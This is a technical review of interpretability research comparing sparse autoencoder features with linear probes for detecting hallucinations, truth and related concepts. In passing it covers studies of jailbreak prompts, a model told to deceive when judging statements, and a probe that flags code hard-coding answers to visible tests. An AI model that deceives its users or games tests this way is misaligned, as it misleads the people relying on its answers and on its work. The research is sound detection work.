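A feature that responds to something other than falsehood could still be a good hallucination detector, as long as it outperforms simpler methods. The main alternative is a linear probe, which needs labelled examples but no sparse autoencoder (SAE). Two recent detectors built on SAE features reportedly scored higher than every method they were compared with. In broader comparisons, where more effort went into the alternatives to SAE features, linear probes mostly did better.

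### Why labels favour a linear probe

A classifier on SAE features gives each example a score

$$S(x) = c + \sum_{j \in K} \beta_j\, a_j(x),$$

where $K$ is the set of features it may use and labelled examples determine the weights $\beta_j$. Before the SAE sets weak values to zero, each strength is a linear function of the activation, $e_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $e_j$ is the feature's encoder direction. With those values, the score becomes

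$$S(x) = \Big(\sum_{j \in K} \beta_j\, e_j\Big) \cdot x + \text{constant}.$$

A linear classifier trained on selected autoencoder features is itself a linear probe, but its direction must be a weighted sum of the chosen features' encoder directions. An unrestricted probe can use any direction, so with enough labelled examples it should do at least as well. The autoencoder also sets weak feature values to zero, which makes the two methods differ slightly and may remove either noise or useful evidence.

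A probe on the SAE's reconstruction has a further handicap, because it cannot use information that exists only in the reconstruction error.

Sparsity could still help when labels are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can separate almost any 3,500 examples perfectly, even with random labels. A classifier that uses a single feature has far fewer weights to adjust, so a close fit is stronger evidence of a real pattern. But when researchers search a large dictionary, some features will fit a small set of labels by chance.

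Sparsity might also help on data that differs from the training examples. A dense probe can combine many small cues that happen to accompany hallucinations in one dataset, whereas a few features for the right concept might still work on other datasets. Researchers can also see what a detector relies on more easily by inspecting a handful of features than thousands of weights.

### A test on 113 datasets

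In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these possibilities on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text and chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They fitted a logistic regression to those features. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network, and tried ten settings for each.

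Their comparison simulates a researcher choosing a method before seeing the test results. They picked the raw-activation method that did best on validation data and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated the process with SAE classifiers among the candidates. Any rise in test AUROC measures the benefit of adding SAEs. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE classifier was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

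Kantamneni and colleagues also found no average improvement from adding SAE classifiers when training data was scarce or unbalanced. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In a third test, they corrupted up to half of the training labels. This would corrupt the validation data too, so they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression on raw activations, and the SAE classifier did worse on average. Results from all three tests were similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

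Only a few of the tasks concern truth. They include common-sense claims, fake news, and right and wrong answers to questions about science, about everyday physics and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The overall average is therefore weak evidence about truth, but some of the individual scores are informative. On everyday physics, logistic regression on raw activations scored 0.885, while the best of six SAE classifiers scored 0.854. On common-sense claims, the best SAE classifier scored 0.708 and logistic regression scored 0.695. That gap is small enough that it could result from choosing the best of six classifiers on the test data.

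A single feature identified fake news with an AUROC of 0.968. Its label refers to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, so the feature seems to respond to topics common in fake news. It would probably miss a false story about an ordinary subject.

In eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, SAE classifiers also often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

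Part of the earlier optimism about SAE classifiers came from a weak comparison. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for them on a dataset about biological weapons when each classifier used a feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. For the baseline, they took the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activation, although single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking maxima raised the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers won from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens:

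$$S = \sum_t \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_r e^{\,q \cdot x_r}}\,(v \cdot x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and the learned vector $v$ is the direction the probe measures. With this baseline available, the SAE classifiers' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

### The negative result from Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Their task was detecting harmful intent in users' requests, which is not directly related to truth. They chose it because they expected sparse classifiers to generalise well to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

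They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. To make the task harder, they also turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters. A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the new data. The best single feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

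The experiment also measured how much the SAE's reconstruction error hurts a linear probe. On prompts like those in training, a probe on the reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one on the raw activations. On the new data it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the SAE trained on chat. If these are AUROC differences, the share of pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand to roughly one in twenty. The part of the activation that the SAE discards therefore mattered more on the new data, where sparsity was supposed to help.

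After this and other negative results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues did not conclude that the method had failed altogether. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of concepts that even a perfect dictionary would split among many features. The same could be true of hallucination, but the experiment does not test that. Heindrich and colleagues studied answerability, which is closer to hallucination, and found both features and probes unreliable on new datasets.

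### Two detectors that report better results

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, built a detector for factual errors in answers from Gemma 2 9B. It works in three stages. The first chooses layers by measuring how far an answer's features $a(x)$ are from the average for correct answers, $\mu$:

$$E(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu \rVert_2^2 .$$

This distance, which Chen and colleagues call potential energy, was about the same for right and wrong answers up to layer 22. The gap between right and wrong answers then grew from layer 23 to layer 35, so they kept those 13 layers.

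The second stage looks for features that favour a wrong answer over the right one. Let $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ be the directions in the residual stream that raise the scores of the two answer tokens. Feature $i$ then contributes

$$C_i = a_i(x)\; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}).$$

If a feature has a strength of 4 and its direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the wrong token and −0.1 with the right one, then $C_i = 4 \times (0.3 - (-0.1)) = 1.6$. Chen and colleagues kept the 100 features with the largest average contributions. In the third stage, they trained a logistic regression on these features to predict whether an answer is wrong.

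The experiment used 1,800 answers to questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Half were wrong, and 360 of the 1,800 served as the test set. GPT-4o labelled the answers and people reviewed the labels. A further test applied the detector, without retraining, to 4,000 answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of error in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. A hallucination here is a claim that the documents contradict or do not support, even if it is true.

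Their detector, RAGLens, records SAE features from one layer at every token of the answer and keeps each feature's highest value, $\bar a_k = \max_t a_{t,k}$. It then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the value reduces uncertainty about whether the answer contains a hallucination. The top 1,000 go into a generalised additive model:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_k f_k(\bar a_k),$$

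where $P$ is the probability of a hallucination. Each $f_k$ is a curve fitted to the training data, so a feature's effect can, for example, rise steeply and then level off.

Xiong and colleagues justify taking the maximum with a theorem about features that fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on each token with probability $p_1$ in answers with a hallucination and $p_0$ in other answers. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the two probabilities, $\pi$ the share of answers with a hallucination, and $T$ the number of tokens. The maximum then carries about

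$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2 \ln 2} \cdot \frac{T\,(p_1 - p_0)^2}{\bar p}$$

bits of information about the label. With $\pi = 0.5$, $T = 100$, $p_1 = 0.002$ and $p_0 = 0.001$, that comes to about 0.012 bits out of a possible 1. A feature like this is nearly useless alone, so a detector would need to combine many of them. The theorem also treats length as fixed. A longer answer gives every feature more chances to fire and leaves more room for an unsupported claim, so part of RAGLens's score may come from length. Xiong and colleagues did not include a baseline that uses only length.

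The tests used Llama 2 7B and 13B and answers with human annotations. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers to questions and descriptions written from structured data. In Dolly, each question comes with a document that someone has checked for relevance. The table gives AUROC scores for both detectors. SAPLMA is an earlier method that trains a supervised probe on a model's activations.

| Detector and model | Task | Score | SAPLMA | Best baseline |
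|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, Gemma 2 9B | HaluEval | 0.929 | 0.791 | HaloScope, 0.844 |
| HalluSAE, Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.643 | HaloScope, 0.789 |
| RAGLens, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.711 | ReDeEP, 0.746 |
| RAGLens, Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.876 | 0.650 | ReDeEP, 0.795 |
| RAGLens, Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.803 | ITI, 0.850 |
| RAGLens, Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.857 | 0.709 | ReDeEP, 0.842 |

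### Were the baselines strong enough?

Neither study includes a well-tuned linear probe. Chen and colleagues used a linear version of SAPLMA fixed at layer 35 of 42, while HalluSAE could use 13 layers selected by its first stage. Layer choice affects the results, as HalluSAE's score on HaluEval fell from 0.93 to 0.88 when it used the last 13 layers instead. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers on raw activations worked best at layer 20 of the same model, though on other tasks.

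HaloScope, the strongest baseline, is a small neural network that takes 21,504 numbers from six layers as input. It was trained on only 1,260 examples, so it may have overfitted. On TriviaQA, HalluSAE beat it by 0.015, only about twice the sampling error of either score. Chen and colleagues also report two different scores for HalluSAE on this test, 0.80 and 0.84.

The probe in the RAGLens comparison, SAPLMA, also seems to have had little tuning. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, it had an AUROC of 0.803 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.549. A detector that ranks answers that well would normally have a much higher balanced accuracy with a sensible threshold. Xiong and colleagues give no details of how they tuned the probe.

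Additional experiments suggest that much of RAGLens's advantage comes from how it combines tokens and features. The table shows RAGLens's AUROC with Llama 2 7B on two parts of RAGTruth.

| Version of the detector | Summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only, additive model | 0.751 | 0.810 |
| Highest values, logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 |
| Highest values, additive model | 0.819 | 0.884 |

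Using the highest values improved the scores, and so did replacing logistic regression with the additive model. But a classifier on raw activations could also combine tokens and fit curves. When Xiong and colleagues applied the same steps to raw activations, the results were about as good as with SAE features when the detector could use many dimensions, but worse when it could use only a few. The dictionary therefore concentrates the signal in fewer numbers, which makes the detector easier to inspect. This doesn't show that features beat a linear probe, because a probe combines all the coordinates into one direction and doesn't need to select a few.

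Thresholding the features, which sets weak values to zero, also made detection worse. With Llama 3.2 1B on TofuEval, a set of meeting summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.687 before thresholding and 0.564 after. The values before thresholding are linear functions of the activation, like a linear probe's output.

RAGLens partly generalises to new data. The Llama 2 7B version trained on RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, and 0.764 on TofuEval. The version trained on AggreFact did much worse, scoring 0.533 on RAGTruth and 0.612 on TofuEval. Xiong and colleagues compared these results only with asking the model to judge the answers itself, so they don't show whether features transfer better than a linear probe.

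Linear probes can also detect unsupported claims. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemma 2 model a source text and a continuation, then trained a linear probe on the activation at the final full stop, using a layer chosen on training data. The probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries, but 0.75 on short stories that end in a contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut. These scores are not comparable with RAGLens's because GPT models wrote the unsupported claims on request, and claims added deliberately may be easier to detect than those a model makes while trying to follow its documents.

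### Why a score of 0.997 can mean little

Linear probes score very high on several current benchmarks. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored less precisely, with 4 bits each, so that they fit on an ordinary graphics card. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe in the best layer.

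| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914 | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| FEVER, claims checked against Wikipedia | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.921 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score by at most 0.01, so the signal that separates the two classes is close to linear.

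The HaluEval-QA scores are far higher than HalluSAE's 0.929, but the tasks differ. HalluSAE was tested on answers that Gemma wrote. Aiersilan ran models on answers from the benchmark, where GPT-style models had written the wrong ones. A probe could therefore learn to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones by their style, without detecting whether they are true.

Aiersilan's results show signs of such a shortcut. In the first layer, the attention of the answer's last token was more spread out for wrong answers. That measure alone separated right from wrong answers on HaluEval-QA with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941, although the first layer has done very little processing. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant evidence when an answer is correct. Length could also explain the difference, because wrong answers may be longer and attention can spread further when there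 are more tokens.

The tests were also small. Aiersilan used 400 items from each benchmark and tested on a fifth of them. With 40 correct and 40 wrong answers, there are 1,600 pairs to rank, so a score of 0.997 means about five are in the wrong order. Reporting the best of roughly 30 layers also raises the score a little.

More importantly, Aiersilan trained and tested every probe on the same benchmark. Scores can change considerably between benchmarks, as in Chen and colleagues' study, where the linear probe's score fell from 0.791 on HaluEval to 0.643 on TriviaQA. A score of 0.997 is therefore no evidence that a probe would catch a new model's hallucinations in ordinary use. It does show that researchers need to compare a new SAE detector with a linear probe on exactly the same answers.

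### Discovering concepts and detecting them

Supporters of SAEs can reply that detection is the wrong test, because an SAE can reveal something that nobody thought to label. To train a probe, a researcher must already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

The negative studies give it some support. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before training the final classifiers, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

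Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature for punctuation separated the two groups because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, a feature fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go". The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature matched the majority's judgement considerably more often than logistic regression did.

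However, a linear probe could reveal the same problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI-written text over millions of ordinary tokens and saw that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels still call detecting such problems the best current case for SAEs. They found it considerably easier with existing SAE tools, and they expect that someone examining a probe would miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important.

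Researchers can also use the two methods in sequence, first finding a concept through a sparse autoencoder feature, then collecting labelled examples of it and training a probe as the final detector.

RAGLens shows how features can help explain why a detector flags an answer. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B activates on precise numbers that the documents do not support. When Xiong and colleagues edited a document to agree with the answer, the feature's activity dropped. This is better evidence of what the feature responds to than a label, though it comes from a few selected examples. They also asked Llama 2 7B to revise its answers, either with a general warning or with the suspicious passages marked. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 32 of 45 original answers, 28 after the general warning and 25 after the passages were marked. The two kinds of feedback differed by only three answers, and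 the study did not test passages marked by a linear probe.

Inspecting features can also expose a weakness in a high-scoring detector. Chen and colleagues describe one HalluSAE feature whose strongest examples are all wrong answers that give the year 1993. They interpret the feature as a mechanism behind a particular type of error. But HalluSAE selects features by the tokens they promote, so this one may simply promote "1993". In that case, it could raise a false alarm when 1993 is the right answer and would miss other wrong years.

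## Do features match the truth directions that supervised probes find?

A linear probe often detects truth better than an SAE feature does, but it needs labels from people to find a truth direction. If an SAE trained without labels learned a feature that matched this direction, that would be good evidence that the direction reflects how the model itself represents truth. However, a feature can match a probe in at least four senses, and it may match in one but not the others.

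| Sense of "match" | Test |
|---|---|
| Similar direction | Measure the angle between the feature's direction and the probe's |
| Same classifications | Compare the scores they give to the same statements |
| Same causal effect | Add or remove each one and compare the model's answers |
| Sum of a few features | See whether a few weighted feature directions add up to the probe's direction |

The last row is restricted to a "few" features because a dictionary usually has far more directions than the residual stream has dimensions. Without that restriction, some weighted sum of features can reproduce almost any direction, usually in many different ways. The classifier that Shiromani and colleagues fitted to SAE features is a sum of selected features by construction, so it can't show whether a separately trained probe is also a sum of a few features.

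### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Heindrich and colleagues found low cosine similarity between their answerability features and their probes. But the best probe for a concept may point in a different direction from the concept itself.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. True statements average $(1, 0)$ and false ones average $(0, 0)$, so the classes differ along $(1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second coordinate contains no information about truth, but it shares most of the first one's noise, so subtracting it cancels much of that noise. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference $\delta$ between the class averages by the inverse of the noise covariance $\Sigma$:

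$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best probe direction, $(1, -0.9)$, has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.81} \approx 0.74$ with $(1, 0)$, the direction in which truth changes an activation. If the noise follows a normal distribution, scoring statements along $(1, 0)$ gives an AUROC of 0.76, while the best probe reaches 0.95.

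Cosine similarity can also make equivalent probes look unrelated. If we add a third coordinate that is the same for every statement, the probes $(1, -0.9, 0)$ and $(1, -0.9, 5)$ rank all statements identically, although their cosine is only 0.26. Real activations vary little in many directions. In the Llama 3.3 70B data from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

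Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a version that takes this into account:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(u, v) = \frac{u^{\top}\Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma\, v}} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the test data, including the difference between classes. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It equals 1 for the two equivalent probes and 0.59 for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.9)$.

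Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using three models and 24 datasets about truth, gender and general text classification. The weighted cosine between each probe and one trained on the test task explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition. Ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%. The relationship was weaker for difference-of-means probes, at 79%. They suggest using weighted cosine for SAE features too, but they tested only probes.

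### A feature's encoder and decoder do different jobs

An SAE also uses separate directions to detect a concept (the encoder) and to represent it (the decoder). A linear probe is like an encoder direction, while a difference-of-means vector is more like a decoder direction. In the two-coordinate example, a perfect truth feature could have an encoder along $(1, -0.9)$ and a decoder along $(1, 0)$. A researcher who compared the best probe with the decoder would get a cosine of 0.74 and might conclude that the match was imperfect.

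Comparing the probe with the encoder has a problem too, because the encoder must also keep the feature inactive on most tokens. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that this requirement shapes encoder directions more than meaning does, and therefore recommends comparing decoder directions to find redundant features. That advice is about comparing features with each other, so it doesn't imply that a probe should resemble a decoder direction.

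Decoder directions don't determine when features fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct activations perfectly. They also derive a formula for how similar two features' effects on the output are, assuming that the output changes linearly with the activation:

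$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k).$$

Here $\rho$ measures how closely the features' strengths agree across inputs, and the matrix $J$ converts a change in the activation into a change in the output. Two features with $\rho = 0.5$ and an output cosine of 0.8 have an effect similarity of 0.4. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect, because $J$ may map both to the same change.

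Decoder cosine and activation similarity often agree when the directions are close. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes and reports that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity. This result does not show how well the measures agree for pairs with lower cosines.

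### Similar accuracy, different effects

Two probes can classify statements with similar accuracy even though moving activations along their directions affects the model differently. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression probe and a difference-of-means probe on statements about cities. They moved activations along each probe's direction while LLaMA 2 models judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

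| Direction, trained on cities | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means had about six times the effect of logistic regression. This fits the two-coordinate example, since logistic regression adjusts its direction to cancel noise and the difference of means does not. In the 70B model, the two methods had almost equal effects on this test.

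A causal effect does not prove that a direction represents truth, either. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction for separating probable from improbable text scored 0.70 on the same test, although probes trained on that data classified truth poorly overall. The Spanish statements were easy for this direction because their truth and probability correlated at 0.95.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

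In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features most closely aligned with a truth direction are the ones that affect the model's answers. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 20. As in Long and colleagues' study, the model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. The statements covered six subjects, such as cities, inventors and translations, in affirmative and negated forms.

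Their probe comes from a regression that separates the effect of a statement's truth from the effect of negation. At the last token of the prompt, it distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They did not use logistic regression, because its most important features depended on how strongly training penalized large weights. With the strongest penalty, only about 4 of the top 30 features were the same as with no penalty, yet accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. Two probes can therefore classify statements in nearly the same way but decompose into quite different features.

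If $w$ is the probe's direction, the SAE allows its score to be written approximately as a sum over features:

$$w \cdot x \approx \text{constant} + \sum_i a_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how much one unit of a feature changes the probe's score. They also ranked them using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's output between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.02 and 2.4 features, so the rankings are related, but weakly.

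Next, they removed groups of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. The "shared" group contains features that rank highly on both lists. They formed the "fitted" group by training a weight for each feature so that a small number of features, given how strongly each one fires, would reproduce the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
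|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction influences the model. Removing the best-aligned features had only about a third of that effect. It took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, so a smaller disturbance doesn't explain the weak effect. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

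Alignment is a poor guide because it doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. For example, a hypothetical feature with $w \cdot d_i = 0.8$ and a strength of 0.1 would add 0.08 to the probe's score, while one with $w \cdot d_i = 0.2$ and a strength of 5 would add 1. Only 3 of the 16 fitted features were also among the 16 best aligned.

The study's title therefore overstates its results. The fitted features changed both the probe's score and the model's answers the most, so the probe did contain useful information about which features matter. Only ranking features by angle failed. The contrast also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%.

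### Do the shared features carry information about truth?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the probe direction's causal effect is localised in the shared features, since removing them changes two-thirds as many answers as removing the whole direction. But removing the features changed the probe's score by only 5%. If they worked mainly through the probe's direction, a change that small should have altered far fewer answers. Their effect probably comes largely from the parts of the features that are perpendicular to the probe's direction. To test this, a researcher could remove only the part of each feature that lies along that direction.

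The features may also promote the word "True" without representing truth. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 of Gemma's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This is partly because Gemma had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but removal still changed 12% of the "True" answers and only 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as controlling the output, not restoring honesty. The effect also varied by type of statement: Gemma's answer changed for 24% of the affirmative translation statements, but for none of the affirmative ones about classes of animals and none of the negated ones about inventors.

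*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* shows that a representation of a model's answer can easily be mistaken for a representation of truth. The study applied Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for a part of the activation space that controls a chosen behaviour, to three models that were checking arithmetic. It found a subspace that could change wrong verdicts into right ones. On new examples, however, a probe on this subspace identified the model's own verdict perfectly but the correct verdict no better than chance.

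Some probe directions are mostly missing from the SAE's dictionary. Tiwari and colleagues also examined a probe on Qwen3 8B that detects code with hard-coded answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the difference in the probe's score between code with and without hard-coded answers. The other 74% was in the reconstruction error, so no selection of features could have explained most of this probe. Removing 50 features fitted to the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the real activations.

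### Why SAEs decompose steering vectors badly

Putting a truth direction into the SAE as if it were an activation, to see which features fire, gives misleading results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024). The paper's main example was a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, made from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B.

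The corrigibility vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ largely decided which features fired. The strongest feature had a value of 95.0 for this vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. Four of the top five features were the same for both.

Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because it lacks components that ordinary activations contain regardless of the text. These components cancel out when researchers subtract one set of activations from another, but the encoder's constants still compensate for them.

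The SAE also can't give features negative values. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were stronger on the negative prompts, so they should have had negative values in the decomposition. Instead, the SAE sets such features to zero and may activate others that point the opposite way. For example, one feature rarely fired on either kind of prompt but appeared in the decomposition because its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a feature that was strong on the negative prompts.

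Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the original activations and subtracting afterwards. For a difference-of-means truth direction, this gives an exact identity:

$$\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = \sum_j \left(\bar a_j^{\text{true}} - \bar a_j^{\text{false}}\right) d_j + \left(\bar e_{\text{true}} - \bar e_{\text{false}}\right).$$

Each $\bar a_j$ is a feature's average strength on one class, and each $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error. A feature that is stronger on false statements gets a negative weight. The truth direction is a sum of a few features if a few terms dominate and the difference in error is small. This identity does not apply to logistic regression, whose direction isn't a difference between activations.

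*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026 workshop) tested the idea on a larger scale. Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four methods at five layers, and checked whether the matching concept feature was among the top 20 in each vector's decomposition. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, or for about four concepts, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from other methods aligned with some features, but mainly ones for formatting and syntax.

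This is strong evidence that a steering vector's top features are an unreliable guide to its meaning. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concepts, because the decomposition can fail for the reasons Mayne and colleagues describe, and the feature labelled as the match may be the wrong one.

### Why a dictionary might not have one truth feature

Training may also make an SAE less likely to learn a general truth feature, even if the model has a general truth direction. Most of the evidence comes from toy models and spelling, so the idea still needs to be tested on truth.

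A feature for true statements might fire on about half of all statements, which would use as much of the sparsity budget as 50 features that each fire on 1% of them. A dictionary could use much less of the budget by having a feature only for false statements, assuming these are rare in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues also showed that SAEs learn some features that fire very often, so frequency alone can't rule out a truth feature.

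Frequent features may be harder to learn cleanly, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. In one test, the data had five features, with two active on average, and one common feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE allowed two active features per input recovered all five. When they allowed only 1.8 on average, the SAE mixed the common feature into the other four, even though it had started from the correct solution.

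In a larger test with 50 features, an SAE that was too sparse had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features at the same sparsity. Training therefore favored the wrong features, and the most frequent features were affected most. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. If true statements tend to be written in an encyclopedic style, for example, such an SAE might blend truth with that style.

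Another risk is absorption, in which a general feature stays off for some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. Suppose a general concept and a specific one have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$ of length 1, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. With a separate feature for each, representing $p + c$ requires a total strength of 2. A single feature along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the activation just as well with a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by using this combined feature and turning off the general one whenever the specific concept is present.

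Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in Gemma 2 2B. One feature fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the first letter, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature usually did, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. When the researchers first deleted the part of the feature along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and no single SAE feature matched the probe's accuracy.

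Only features that imply truth could absorb it in the same way. A feature for correct pairs of city and country could do so, but a feature for claims about cities could not, because such claims can be false. If the feature for correct pairs did absorb truth, a general truth feature might stay inactive on "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". A search for the feature with the highest cosine similarity to a truth probe could then miss the one that mattered for this sentence.

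Feature splitting could also give the dictionary a separate truth feature for each topic. If a probe's direction were an equal sum of $k$ perpendicular topic features, its cosine with each would be $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 25 topics, each cosine would be only 0.2, even though the sum of the features would match the probe's direction exactly.

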